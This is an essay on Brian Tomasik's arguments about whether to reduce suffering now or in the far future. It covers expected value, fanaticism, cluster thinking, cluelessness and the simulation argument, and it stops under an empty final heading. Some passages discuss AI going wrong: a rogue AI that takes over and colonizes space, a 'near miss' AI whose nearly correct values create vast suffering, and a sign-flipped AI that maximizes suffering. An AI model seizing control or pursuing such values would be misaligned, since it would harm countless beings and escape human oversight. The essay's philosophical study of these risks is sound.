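# Brian Tomasik on Reducing Suffering Now or in the Far Future

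## Why does the far future seem to matter more, and can that reasoning be trusted?

Brian Tomasik (born 1987) is an American researcher who writes about how to reduce suffering in people, animals and digital minds that don't exist yet. He studied computer science, mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College and worked as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013. In 2013 he co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Most of his work appears on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. Effective altruists are people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. A profile of Tomasik on their discussion site, the EA Forum, credits him, perhaps more than anyone else, with establishing wild animal welfare as a field.

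Tomasik gives priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. He holds negative utilitarianism, the strictest family of suffering-focused views. An altruist with such views can do short-term work, aimed at suffering in the coming years or decades, or far-future work, which in Tomasik's use means trying to make a long future more humane. His usual example of short-term work is the Humane Slaughter Association, a charity that tries to make the killing of farm animals less painful. Much far-future work is research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) describes people studying which technologies, institutions and values make such outcomes more likely, turning the findings into recommendations for AI design, and helping later generations gain the capacity to act.

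Tomasik starts by comparing the two kinds of work by their expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. By this rule, a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping a thousand animals is worth as much as helping ten for certain. Few people object to the rule at ordinary odds, but problems arise when the odds are tiny and the stakes are enormous.

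### A more humane future, as distinct from a likelier one

People who worry about the far future often try first to prevent human extinction. Tomasik leaves out most of that work because if humanity survives engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and asteroids, it may colonize space, which he thinks would probably multiply suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a roughly 70% chance that colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate covers only suffering, and he grants that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too. A reader who weighs happiness equally could therefore accept his whole forecast and still favor colonization.

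The forecast rests on a few ways that space colonization could increase suffering. Settlers might seed other planets with wildlife, most of which would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists or machines might run detailed simulations of evolution or warfare, with sentient creatures inside them. Some useful algorithms in large computer systems might resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to count as suffering. Tomasik also considered ways that colonization could reduce suffering, such as missions to help wild animals on alien worlds, but found them weaker. Nobody has found any alien animals, and because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, a civilization that harvested the rest could run vastly more minds than any rescue mission could reach.

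He also considers whether aliens would colonize space if humans don't. Suppose that colonizers with human values would cause half as much suffering as aliens, but that human values have only a 50% chance of surviving colonization, and that something as bad as the aliens would take over if they didn't. Human colonization would then have three quarters of the expected harm of alien colonization. It would be better than leaving space empty of humans only if aliens had more than a 75% chance of arriving in our absence, and Tomasik finds a figure that high hard to defend. He admits that this result depends on its assumptions, so he remains uncertain whether the total effect of colonization is good or bad. He doesn't recommend fighting it, because he expects that others would go ahead anyway. He would rather make a deal in which suffering reducers let the enthusiasts have their spacefaring future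 in return for safeguards.

AI is an exception because a rogue AI that killed everyone would probably colonize space itself, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no Earth-based civilization to do so. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need science, worker robots and factories, and Tomasik expects some of these to involve suffering. Work on AI risk therefore mostly changes what kind of future arrives, so it counts as far-future work by his definition. In 2015 he thought it reasonably likely that such work reduces suffering on balance.

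In a later essay on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik is less sure. He describes a "near miss", an AI that has learned human values almost correctly. It might try to fill space with happy creatures but get their minds slightly wrong, leaving them depressed or anxious on a cosmic scale. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to do this. The danger is close to zero without alignment research, peaks at some intermediate level of alignment, and vanishes when alignment is perfect. Tomasik does not know which side of the peak we are on. He also doubts that near misses are clearly worse overall than indifferent machines, which would not avoid simulating agony if it helped their calculations.

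### Two charities and a very small number

Tomasik (2015), in *Should altruists focus on reducing short-term or far-future suffering?*, compares two imaginary charities. One, ST, helps at most billions of animals in the near term. The other, LT, helps none of them but is 1% better than ST at pushing the far future in a good direction. He assumes that future contains the equivalent of 10^38 humans living for 10^10 years, or 10^48 years of life.

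Nobody can steer all of those lives, so he scales the total down by what he calls a "small multiplier", written here as m. With a billion (10^9) animals for ST, the comparison becomes:

Expected value of ST = 10^9 + m × 10^48

Expected value of LT = 0 + 1.01 × m × 10^48

If we subtract the long-term part of ST from both sides, LT comes out ahead whenever 0.01 × m × 10^48 is larger than 10^9. So m has to exceed 10^9 ÷ 10^46, which is 10^-37, or one in ten trillion trillion trillion. The calculation is rough (for instance, it compares animals helped with years of life), but correcting that by a factor of a thousand would only move the threshold to 10^-34.

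The multiplier stands for five separate doubts:

- There may be no far future, or it may contain few sentient beings.
- Anthropic arguments, which reason from the fact of our being the observers we are, count against our holding so privileged a position over the future of the galaxy.
- Evolution may push the future to the same place whatever we do now, or random noise may wash our efforts out.
- Future people may already prevent most of the preventable suffering, leaving nothing for today's altruists to add.
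- Even if none of this applies, we may not know which way to push.

If the five doubts were independent and equally severe, each would have to cut our influence by a factor of about 25 million for their product to reach 10^-37. Even a very sceptical thousandfold discount for each would leave the product 22 orders of magnitude above that threshold. The anthropic doubt deserves the most attention because its penalty might grow in proportion to the size of the future, and the simulation argument gives a concrete reason why it could.

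A weaker part of the calculation is the 1% figure, which Tomasik assumes for the sake of the example. If LT were 1% worse than ST at improving the future, the same arithmetic would favor ST just as strongly. ST has long-run effects too, which effective altruists call flow-through effects. The calculation therefore supports the claim that long-run effects far outweigh short-run ones for both charities, but it doesn't show which charity's long-run effects are better. *Should altruists prioritize the far future*, a supplement to Tomasik's essay, distinguishes how much of the expected suffering lies in the far future from how much of the difference made by a typical action lies there. A huge share of one does not guarantee a huge share of the other.

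The academic philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have since defended a similar argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They hold that in the most important decisions we face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near term. Their claim is about value in general, while Tomasik's is about suffering.

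He has other arguments for far-future work, and most of them don't depend on astronomical numbers. One is that most people care less about later generations, so anyone who does care should find easy opportunities to help that others have passed over. But Tomasik noted in 2015 that AI was becoming less neglected. That January, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, possibly more than the older Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised in the previous decade. Suffering may still be neglected, and *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that policy discussions still largely overlook it.

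Another argument for focusing on the far future is flexibility. Humane slaughter could turn out to be excellent for the far future, but only by luck. People who study the long run can choose from every cause, and at worst they will end up recommending humane slaughter anyway. But Tomasik also cautions that the discipline of getting concrete results may be worth more than it seems in theory.

Tomasik also thinks scope neglect, the tendency to feel about as satisfied by helping a few as by helping a great many, leads people to put too much weight on having a high chance of making some difference. That is a reason to distrust the feeling that short-term work is obviously better, but it isn't evidence that far-future work succeeds.

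Tomasik's boldest supporting argument is about guessing, and it depends on the size of the stakes. Critics say that intuitions about speculative charities are close to worthless. Tomasik answers that they need only be right 50.0000000001% of the time on even-odds gambles. The margin of right guesses over wrong ones is then two in a trillion, which exceeds the 10^-37 threshold by a factor of about 2 × 10^25. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also requires some reason to believe that the true figure is 50.0000000001% and not 49.9999999999%, and the size of the stakes doesn't give one to a person with no evidence either way.

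### When the biggest number always wins

Tomasik does not expect any one of the doubts he lists to defeat the argument. If the argument is wrong, he thinks the most likely fault is more basic: the practice of maximizing expected value over tiny chances of vast benefits. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), he defines far-future fanaticism as the view that short-term effects are negligible except through their influence on the far future. He advises being extremely suspicious of any simple argument that one action matters 10^30 times as much as another.

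The standard warning against this reasoning is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to rule the world outside our simulation and offers to save an unimaginable number of lives if you pay five dollars. You don't believe it, but if the stranger names a big enough number, paying has a higher expected value than anything else you could do with the money. Tomasik calls the far-future argument a mild case of the same thing. That seems fair, since both arguments let a huge payoff outweigh a low probability, but a long future is vastly more probable than the mugger's story.

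Tomasik reports that in practice his answer keeps changing. Philosophers use the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument that would reverse the judgment of an action once taken into account, and he says that whenever he thought he had reached the last one, he found another. In one example from his own work, he notes that there is some chance that future civilizations will create infinite suffering, so any improvement in the odds of preventing it outweighs everything finite. He offers this to strengthen the case for the far future, but it also makes the 10^48 years of life irrelevant and makes the ranking of charities depend on guesses about infinity.

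The essay on near misses on Essays on Reducing Suffering describes an even sharper reversal. In its scenario, an AI has a perfect copy of human values except for one error that flips the sign, so it produces as much as possible of whatever people most want to avoid. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, values that oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while the flipped version would cause nearly all the suffering possible. So if the chance of the error is above one in a million, expected suffering would be lower if nobody opposed it. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and does not accept the conclusion outright, but a suffering reducer who always followed the biggest number would have to accept it.

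One response, defended by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, is that the method is right and we should accept even its unwelcome conclusions. *In defence of fanaticism* compares saving one person from malaria for certain, at a cost of $2,000, with speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Wilkinson argues that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can be the better choice, because denying this leads to worse problems. People who deny it may have to let their judgments depend on distant events that their actions cannot affect, or accept verdicts they know they would reject if they learned more. These problems are real, but Wilkinson is asking what to choose once we have the probabilities. Tomasik's calculation also depends on whether anyone can tell a probability of 10^-30 from one of 10^-40.

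### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky addressed that question in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In sequence thinking, you build one model of the decision, make your best guess at each part and accept the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the decision from several perspectives and weigh their conclusions by how robust each perspective is. Robustness here means roughly the odds that a conclusion would hold up after more information and thought.

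Karnofsky illustrates this with two charities, one that vaccinates children and one that does research to improve the odds of space colonization. His sequence thinker, trying to be careful, cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95% for speculation, weak organization, doubtful experts and poor track record. The vaccine estimate gets two cuts of 50%. Together, these cuts shrink the space charity's estimate only 2,000 times more than the vaccine charity's. If the space charity's raw estimate is a million times larger, it still comes out 500 times ahead.

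A cluster thinker uses the same facts and calculation, but limits how much the calculation can affect the decision. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The cluster thinker then chooses the vaccines because of expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organization.

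Karnofsky's main reason for disregarding the size of the number is that a single bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. He cites Robin Hanson's ten-step case for having one's body frozen after death, in which each step has a probability between 50% and 80%. If one step's probability should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot a step like that, the answer is badly wrong. This objection is weaker against Tomasik's calculation than it looks, because a margin of 37 orders of magnitude would survive a missing factor of 100,000, though not one that grows with the future or reverses the sign. Karnofsky also points to forecasting, where people get good results by combining several models and distrusting outliers. If one model's output differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's builders would suspect a coding error.

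The cap also has odd results. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Robert Wiblin imagined giving the space charity five out of five for potential impact while believing that only the solar system exists. If astronomers then discovered that the universe was 10^22 times larger, the score would still be five out of five, and the vaccine charity would still win by the same margin. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinkers will fail less often but will fail where the most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed, and did not think it obviously irrational to leave the decision unchanged. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, raised the same worry as Wiblin. He argued that if an action might cause a nuclear meltdown, that possibility should outweigh any number of confident observations about rudeness and company policy.

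Tomasik draws on both sides and proposes two remedies for fanaticism. One is to adopt stabilizing heuristics, rules of thumb that stop a fringe possibility from taking over whenever it seems to dominate. He came to respect such rules partly through robotics, where machines that plan their route by elaborate calculation tend to do worse than simpler ones that just react, unless the planning machines have enormous computing power. The other remedy is to avoid acting rashly on any such possibility and first build organizations, knowledge and motivation, so that wiser successors can carry the analysis further. He considers this capacity-building basically right and treats the heuristics as a safeguard. Capacity-building also makes sense to a sequence thinker, since more information has expected value.

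He applied this to his own cause in Essays on Reducing Suffering's *My donations past and present*, where he advised suffering reducers to spend several years on foundational questions before committing much to concrete projects. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik, 2013) extends the idea to activities that look good across many scenarios, such as philosophical inquiry and institutions that help people cooperate. But Buhler (2025) points out in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* that an unknown crucial consideration could upset the judgment that these activities are robust, just as it could upset any other. Waiting guards against haste, but it doesn't guarantee that whoever ends up with the capacity will use it well.

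Tomasik points out that none of this amounts to a case for the short term. If no uncertain argument may carry unlimited weight, then the prospect of 10^48 years of life can't settle the matter alone, but it still counts for something, and other considerations can favour either side. Common sense favours far-future work because the future is neglected and offers more freedom to choose among causes, but it also favours short-term work because of the Humane Slaughter Association's practical record. Persuading a cluster thinker requires making an argument more robust. Karnofsky says he first took effective altruists' views on global catastrophic risks for naive chains of logic, then gave them more weight when he saw how much research lay behind them. Tomasik thinks the case for the far future is somewhat stronger but not decisive, and he still wants at least about 40% of his resources to go to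 short-term work.

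## How do side effects and unknown consequences change the comparison?

A charity that makes slaughter less painful may also change laws, train staff and shift what the public thinks we owe animals, and some of those changes may last. Every charity has flow-through effects like these, so comparing work on present suffering with work on the far future mostly means comparing their long-run effects.

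Suppose a far-future charity does a million units of long-run good per dollar. A short-term charity does 1% as much, or 10,000 units, plus some good in the present. The far-future charity is then at most 100 times better. If the future is a trillion times larger than expected, both long-run figures grow by the same factor, and the ratio is still at most 100.

The 1% figure is invented, and the comparison depends on it. If the short-term charity did only a billionth as much long-run good, the far-future charity could be a billion times as effective. If the short-term charity's long-run effect were harmful, the far-future charity might be the only one worth funding. Tomasik argues that fractions as tiny as a billionth are very unlikely. By expected value he means the estimate someone would reach after years of studying a charity. A novice might reasonably put an unfamiliar charity's effect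 at zero, but long study nearly always turns up some reason to expect net good or net harm.

### How far apart are charities?

In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), Tomasik estimates that many charities differ by at most about 10 to 100 times in what an extra donation achieves, and probably by less than about 5 times within one field, though elsewhere in the essay he allows up to 10. His estimate covers roughly the better half of registered American charities, and he thinks some of them do harm on a similar scale.

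A charity with a huge lead on its main measure rarely has the same lead on everything else. Tomasik imagines charity A scoring 1,000 on its most visible effect and charity B scoring 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so a 1,000-fold lead shrinks to 147-fold.

People also move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a useless cause later move to a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is about 5% as good as recruiting for the valuable one. A useless cause can also draw people away from valuable ones. Tomasik considers Homeopaths Without Borders, whose medicines don't work. If 5% of its donors would otherwise have given to Oxfam or UNICEF, and extra money brings in donors at the usual rate, the harm a dollar to the homeopaths does by diverting donors is about 5% of the good a dollar to Oxfam does.

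A donation also achieves less if someone else would have given the money anyway, which is more likely when the charity is excellent. In 2014, Tomasik guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year, which made each dollar look extremely valuable. He expected the field to grow until the early work was a tiny share of the total, and by late 2017 he thought this had largely happened. But he concedes that early work may matter most because it attracts later money.

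Tomasik's case rests partly on modesty. In 2008 he asked people at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, what they were working on. They described work in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science, none of which seemed to him even ten times better than what good academics were doing. He first concluded that the institute's work wasn't very important, but later decided that the academics' work was more important than he had realized.

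Tomasik's most speculative reason for relieving suffering now is that our decisions may be correlated with those of other people who reason as we do, including enormous numbers of people in the future. Choosing to help now might then be evidence about what they will choose. In a made-up example, shaping AI directly reduces future suffering by 10^-20 percent, while choosing to help now implies that 10^40 future people will make slightly better choices, which reduces it by 10^-19 percent. He admits that the correlation could just as well favor far-future work.

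*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, argues for larger gaps by treating side effects as multiplying a charity's direct impact instead of adding to it. If two charities have the same average multiplier and it doesn't vary with direct impact, a 1,000-fold gap in direct impact stays a 1,000-fold gap overall. Which model fits depends on the side effect. Training a doctor adds about the same benefit wherever it happens, but a charity that saves more lives may also inspire more donors. In the comments, Tomasik agreed that qualities such as intelligence and experience can multiply a charity's effectiveness.

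Some data also count against the claim that gaps within fields are small. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* reports that estimates for global health programs fit a distribution in which a few programs do far more good than the rest. That is hard to reconcile with Tomasik's factor of 5 if only health counts, although his figure also allows for side effects and for what other donors would do. According to the reading list *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that experts see much larger differences in effectiveness between charities than lay people do.

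How much charities differ in effectiveness matters when they compete for money. Tomasik imagines a fundraiser who can raise either $500 from people who wouldn't otherwise give or $600 from people who already support other charities. If those other charities do almost no good by comparison, the $600 is better. But if they do more than a sixth as much good per dollar as the fundraiser's charity, the fundraiser should choose the $500.

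### Wild animals and the coincidence objection

Even a tenfold gap is a good reason to choose the better charity. It would also be quite a coincidence if the best way to help animals this decade were the best way to improve the next billion years. Tomasik accepts that an organization aiming at the far future will probably have better effects on it. But he replies that there are many more short-term charities, so one of them might have better long-run effects than any charity focused on the far future. This shows only that such a charity could exist. A donor would still have to find it, and that search would itself be far-future research.

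Among near-term causes, wild-animal suffering is the most promising for improving the far future. The belief that nature is full of suffering would matter to anyone deciding whether to take wildlife to a space colony, while a better way to stun cattle may never matter there. Tomasik suggests that research on helping wild animals now can lead more people to take the problem seriously, which might make them more cautious about spreading wildlife to other planets or into simulations. Small concrete projects may also inspire people more than talk about a distant future.

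Wild-animal research could plausibly influence the long run this way, but Tomasik doesn't estimate how likely any step is. The research could also have the opposite effect. If scientists found ways to make wild animals' lives better, settlers might feel freer to bring animals with them.

How people come to care about animals can also affect whether they worry about suffering in nature. Someone who gives up eating chickens may later start to worry about predation, and then about insects. But many vegetarians are committed to preserving wilderness, which Tomasik thinks contains vast suffering. He first favored campaigns for vegetarianism and later leaned toward welfare reforms, partly because he thought people who care about welfare would be more likely to see suffering in nature as a problem.

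### Why the unknowns don't cancel out

These are all side effects that somebody has thought of. In 2005, a friend told Tomasik that utilitarianism doesn't work because every action has a million consequences and nobody can assess them all. Tomasik replied that safer seat belts prevent injuries and that their unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so the unknowns cancel out and seat belts are good.

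In 2013 he wrote an imaginary continuation in which he argues with his younger self. People saved by seat belts will each eat over a thousand chickens and even more fish, so perhaps seat belts are bad. But safer cars encourage driving, and driving leads to parking lots, which leave fewer wild animals to live short lives and die painfully, so perhaps seat belts are good. More driving also means more greenhouse gases, which could cause political instability and make compromise harder in the far future. Then again, people who feel safer may plan further ahead. At each step the younger Tomasik assumes that everything else cancels out, and he keeps changing his mind.

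The assumption fails because it makes the answer depend on where you happen to stop thinking. Choosing only charities with rigorous evidence doesn't help, since a trial can show that bed nets save lives without showing that the total effect of saving those lives is good.

Tomasik's remedy is to promote cooperation, reflection and good institutions, the same kind of work he offers as an answer to fanaticism. He leaves out economic growth and most technology because they may speed up dangers as much as safeguards. He asks what an altruist in 1800 could have done for us. That person knew almost nothing of modern economics, biology or computing and would probably have chosen the wrong specific issue to work on, but might have guessed correctly that peace, reflection and good institutions would matter.

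Tomasik defends this on expected value, though it may sound like risk aversion. Many specific projects are about as likely to do harm as good, so their expected value is close to zero, while broad improvements are more likely to do good. He applies the same reasoning to infinite stakes. Everything we do has some bearing on them, so they aren't a reason to favor one strange project, and we would need much more wisdom to handle them.

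The remedy, making people wiser and better informed, is riskier for those with unusual values. Most people want life to spread, and a negative utilitarian may expect a wiser majority to spread it more effectively. Suppose 99 people want to colonize space, one opposes it, and each has one unit of influence. If better knowledge makes everyone 10% more effective, the majority's lead grows from 98 units to 107.8.

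Tomasik still thinks a wiser future is probably better for the minority. Wiser people might sympathize more with the view that suffering is especially bad. Even if they didn't, they might see that compromise usually serves their own goals, and make concessions that require little sacrifice. The example of the 99 leaves out such compromise because it assumes the two sides have nothing to trade. But a majority that can get what it wants without the minority has less reason to bargain, and Tomasik calls his conclusion more tenuous for people with unusual values.

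### Can anyone estimate what they haven't thought of?

Tomasik also tried to model unknown considerations directly. In his example, a boy named Andrew sees people at a blood drive being stuck with needles and decides he wouldn't like to take part, which counts as −1. Over the years he makes five discoveries.

| What Andrew comes to believe | Update | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Donated blood saves lives | +3 | 2 |
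| The people it saves damage the environment | −5 | −3 |
| Human activity also kills individual animals that matter | −2 | −5 |
| Wild animals suffer anyway, and more humans means fewer of them | +10 | 5 |
| Giving blood takes time | −1 | 4 |

Andrew can treat these updates as a sample and use them to predict the next one. Their mean is 1, which is a weak sign that new discoveries will tend to favor giving blood. But the standard error, a measure of how far the sample mean is likely to be from the true one, is 2.6, so he can learn almost nothing from the mean. A hundred discoveries with the same mean and spread would reduce the standard error to about 0.6, which would still not be conclusive.

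The model works best when the evidence is lopsided. Nearly every known consideration counts against starting fights with strangers, so the next one probably will too. For harder questions, Tomasik notes that the result depends on how you count considerations. If Andrew splits the +10 into 2 for wild vertebrates and 8 for invertebrates, the mean falls to 0.83 and the standard error to about 1.9, though he has learned nothing new. Later discoveries may also be larger than earlier ones, because each has more to overturn.

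Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, told Tomasik that the discoveries also depend on one another, and that new ones could change our whole system of values. An average of five fixed numbers, as in Andrew's example, can't account for this. The discovery about wild animals is worth 10 only because Andrew had already accepted that individual animals matter, and it might also lead him to drop the environmentalism behind the −5.

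Another problem is that the considerations people come across aren't a random sample. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that a bias toward action may lead us to notice arguments for intervening, while a fear of doing harm may lead us to notice arguments against it. The sample also depends on what we happen to read and whom we talk to, so Andrew might have reached a different conclusion if he had read different books.

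DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean that many possible consequences haven't occurred to us in any detail, or at all. He argues that we should therefore give an action a range of expected values instead of a single number, and call it better than another only if its expected value is higher under every reasonable set of assumptions about those consequences. In one example, he supposes that research on keeping AI under control could change the chance that rogue AIs take over and colonize space by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. He made up these figures, but he argues that nobody has grounds for a much narrower range.

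He also asks whether the goal of any supposedly robust plan is good all things considered, and whether the plan would achieve that goal without doing worse damage elsewhere. Tomasik's remedy has trouble with both questions. Jim Buhler's doubt about judgments of robustness applies here, and he also argues that someone who can't tell whether our descendants will do more good than harm has no basis for wanting to make them more capable. DiGiovanni adds that the example of the altruist of 1800 is weak evidence, because two centuries of human life on Earth are very different from a future of space colonies and artificial minds. Even the record on Earth looks worse once you count farm animals, since stable and prosperous societies built factory farms.

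### Ben West's reply

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that much unawareness is just unfinished thinking. Suppose you know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chickens spend more days in bad conditions per calorie. You may still not have noticed that a campaign against beef could therefore increase suffering. When someone points it out, you learn only an implication of facts you already knew.

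West assumes that a rational person can't predict which way further thought will move an estimate, since otherwise the person should move it now. Let v be your estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the expected square of the change that further thought would make to it. Then:

Chance that further thought reverses the ranking ≤ 1 / (1 + v² / R)

If Andrew's total is 4 and he expects it to move by about 2, R is 4 and the chance of a reversal is at most one in five. If he expects it to move by about 8, the limit is 80%, which is too high to be much use. West proposes estimating R from past updates, on the assumption that people usually think of the biggest considerations first. Stockfish, the leading chess program, does something similar by searching longer when its preferred move keeps changing.

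This improves on the seat-belt argument. The younger Tomasik also expected unknown effects to balance, but he ignored how large they might be. In West's model, a big surprise makes you less confident. Andrew's largest update came fourth, so he should be wary of assuming that no large updates remain.

The formula is sound, but it helps only if you can estimate R. West acknowledges that if we keep finding considerations that overturn our views, the limit may be too high to be useful. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess programs can rely on experience from huge numbers of similar games, while the far future may be unlike anything we've seen. West agreed that some skepticism about estimating R is warranted. He also says his method covers only what follows from information we already have. The seat-belt story meets that condition fairly well, since most people know about chickens and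 parking lots, but the method doesn't cover what aliens or digital minds will be like. DiGiovanni would reject the starting point, because he denies that we can justify a single number for v.

### Does cluelessness favor short-term work?

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. It doesn't automatically favor short-term work, because short-term work such as humane slaughter also has unknown long-run effects. Short-term work gains an advantage only if we are justified in choosing based on near-term effects.

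In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) explains that the answer depends on where you think his argument goes wrong. If you think you can set aside the consequences you're clueless about, you should arguably work on near-term causes. If you think you should always make a best guess about total consequences, you should include even the strangest long-run considerations. If you think some cautious steps, such as saving money until we know more, avoid the problem, you should take those steps. Tomasik's remedy is closest to this last position. *A case for ignoring unawareness* instead recommends relying on simple, robust arguments, but DiGiovanni's objection to such rules of thumb is that someone still has to explain why they would track an action's total consequences.

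Philosophers call setting those consequences aside "bracketing". The result can depend on how you group the consequences. DiGiovanni's colleague Jesse Clifton gives the example of persuading people to eat fewer animal products. This spares farm animals, but farming also takes up wild habitat, so less of it may mean more wild animals and more suffering among them. If you're clueless about the total effect, you could bracket the effects on wild animals and support the campaign, or bracket the effects on farm animals and oppose it.

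DiGiovanni has proposed bracketing whole moral views instead, which he calls metanormative bracketing. Suppose you care about the total consequences for everyone but also give some weight to following your conscience. You can't rule out that kicking a puppy would shock an onlooker into working harder on AI safety, so you can't use the first view to decide whether to do it. Kicking the puppy would still violate your conscience, so you set the first view aside and don't do it. DiGiovanni thinks this approach plausibly favors near-term work. But he concedes that someone who also gives weight to precise guesses about the far future could reach the opposite conclusion, because the stakes in those guesses are so large. He avoids that result by judging the reasons behind such guesses to be weak, which reopens the old dispute over how much weight to give a huge but speculative number.

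Vinding offered two other approaches in two essays in 2025. One is to act on virtues such as compassion, which can guide us even when we can't add up the consequences. The other is to give less weight to consequences that are vast and remote. Both make it easier to justify relieving suffering now without requiring us to ignore the future. Buhler objects that giving some consequences less weight is arbitrary, and that avoiding such arbitrariness was a large part of the appeal of impartial ethics.

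The EA Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of the argument for cluelessness drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won, and Vinding tied for second with an essay on degrees of justification (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Clifton, DiGiovanni and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had all argued for cluelessness themselves. Aldred and Tremlett reported that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds.

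## What follows if we might be living in a simulation?

One doubt in Tomasik's two-charity calculation is that we may only seem to live at the start of a vast future. This doubt could grow as fast as the size of that future. A civilization with enough computers to fill space with minds could also run ancestor simulations, detailed simulations of a planet before its inhabitants colonize space. Some of the simulated people would believe they lived on Earth in the early 21st century. If they greatly outnumber the originals, we are probably among them, and our world will probably end when somebody switches off the simulation.

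The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument. He argues that either nearly all civilizations die out before they can run such simulations, or nearly all the survivors choose not to, or we are almost certainly in one. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom put the chance that we are simulated at about 20%.

### From living for today to helping today

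The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, imagined a one-night simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run so that a guest from the future can join in. A simulated person at that party has no reason to save for retirement, and can't help the poor in Ethiopia because the simulation doesn't include Ethiopia. Nobody could know they were in that particular simulation, but if few simulations last through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than it appears. Hanson concluded that, all else equal, we should care less about humanity's future and live more for today.

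Tomasik traces his interest to a forum post, Stafforini's (2013) *The simulation argument and human extinction*, which argued that extinction is as bad as classical utilitarians think only if future civilizations never run ancestor simulations. If humanity is about to die out anyway, there is little to save, and if we are simulated, the simulators may start again. Aron Vallinder replied that if each of Bostrom's three possibilities has a one-in-three chance, the value of preventing extinction falls to a third of what it was, which hardly matters when the future is so large.

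In his 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik avoids this objection by considering how simulations affect short-term work. He uses "a copy of you" to mean anything that makes decisions exactly as you do. It must share your experiences and behavior for a while, but its surroundings can differ. If you have copies in a billion simulations and you decide to help some animals, a billion other groups of animals get the same help. If you decide to work on the far future, all your copies do too, but only the unsimulated ones have a far future to improve.

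The essay's epigraph comes from Steven Kaas (steven0461 online). In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) asked whether we can get more value from controlling things that probably exist many times over or from a tiny chance of controlling everything. Kaas thought the simulation case deserved more analysis but doubted that anyone would want to base an argument on it.

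### The leverage penalty

Hanson had also suggested a more general answer to Pascal's mugging. In a world with a vast number of people, hardly anyone can decide the fate of all the others. So the chance that you can help some number of people should fall roughly in proportion to that number, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and found a problem with it. In his *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. If you applied the full penalty, you would have to keep believing the offer was bogus, however much evidence you saw.

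Tomasik derives a penalty from the possibility of simulations rather than simply assuming one. If the future doubles in size and the same share of it goes to ancestor simulations, twice as many people will wrongly think they live at its beginning, which cuts your chance of being one of the originals by about half.

### The formula

Tomasik's example of short-term work is replacing grass lawns with gravel so that fewer insects are born to suffer. His example of far-future work is spreading the idea that it's wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems, because the wild animals in them could suffer. Both would have flow-through effects, but he treats each action as if it helped only in its own period.

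He measures experience in "sent-years", where one sent-year is the experience of a typical human over a year. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience, a year of its life counts as 0.01. The calculation needs five quantities:

- N is the experience that an average civilization will produce on its computers in the far future, counting those that die out first.
- E is the experience on its home planet in the near term, say the next century or two.
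- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience, because future minds may feel more intensely or be easier to help.
- D is a discount for how much harder it is to help anyone in the far future.
- F is the share of all that future experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets about to colonize space, with their animals included.

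For every E sent-years on a real planet, then, there are F × N on simulated ones. If simulators copy each kind of planet about as often as it really occurs, the chance that we are on a real one is:

P = E / (E + F × N)

Tomasik assumes that simulations are too short to have a far future, so far-future work pays off only on a real planet. Its value, L, is P × N × T × D. Short-term work helps on both kinds of planet, so its value, S, is E. Dividing one by the other gives:

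L/S = P × N × T × D / E = T × D / (E/N + F)

Tomasik estimates that E/N is perhaps 10^-30 or less. Unless F is about that small too, E/N hardly affects the ratio, which is roughly T × D / F. Making the future a trillion times larger then adds almost nothing to the case for working on it.

### One observer or many copies

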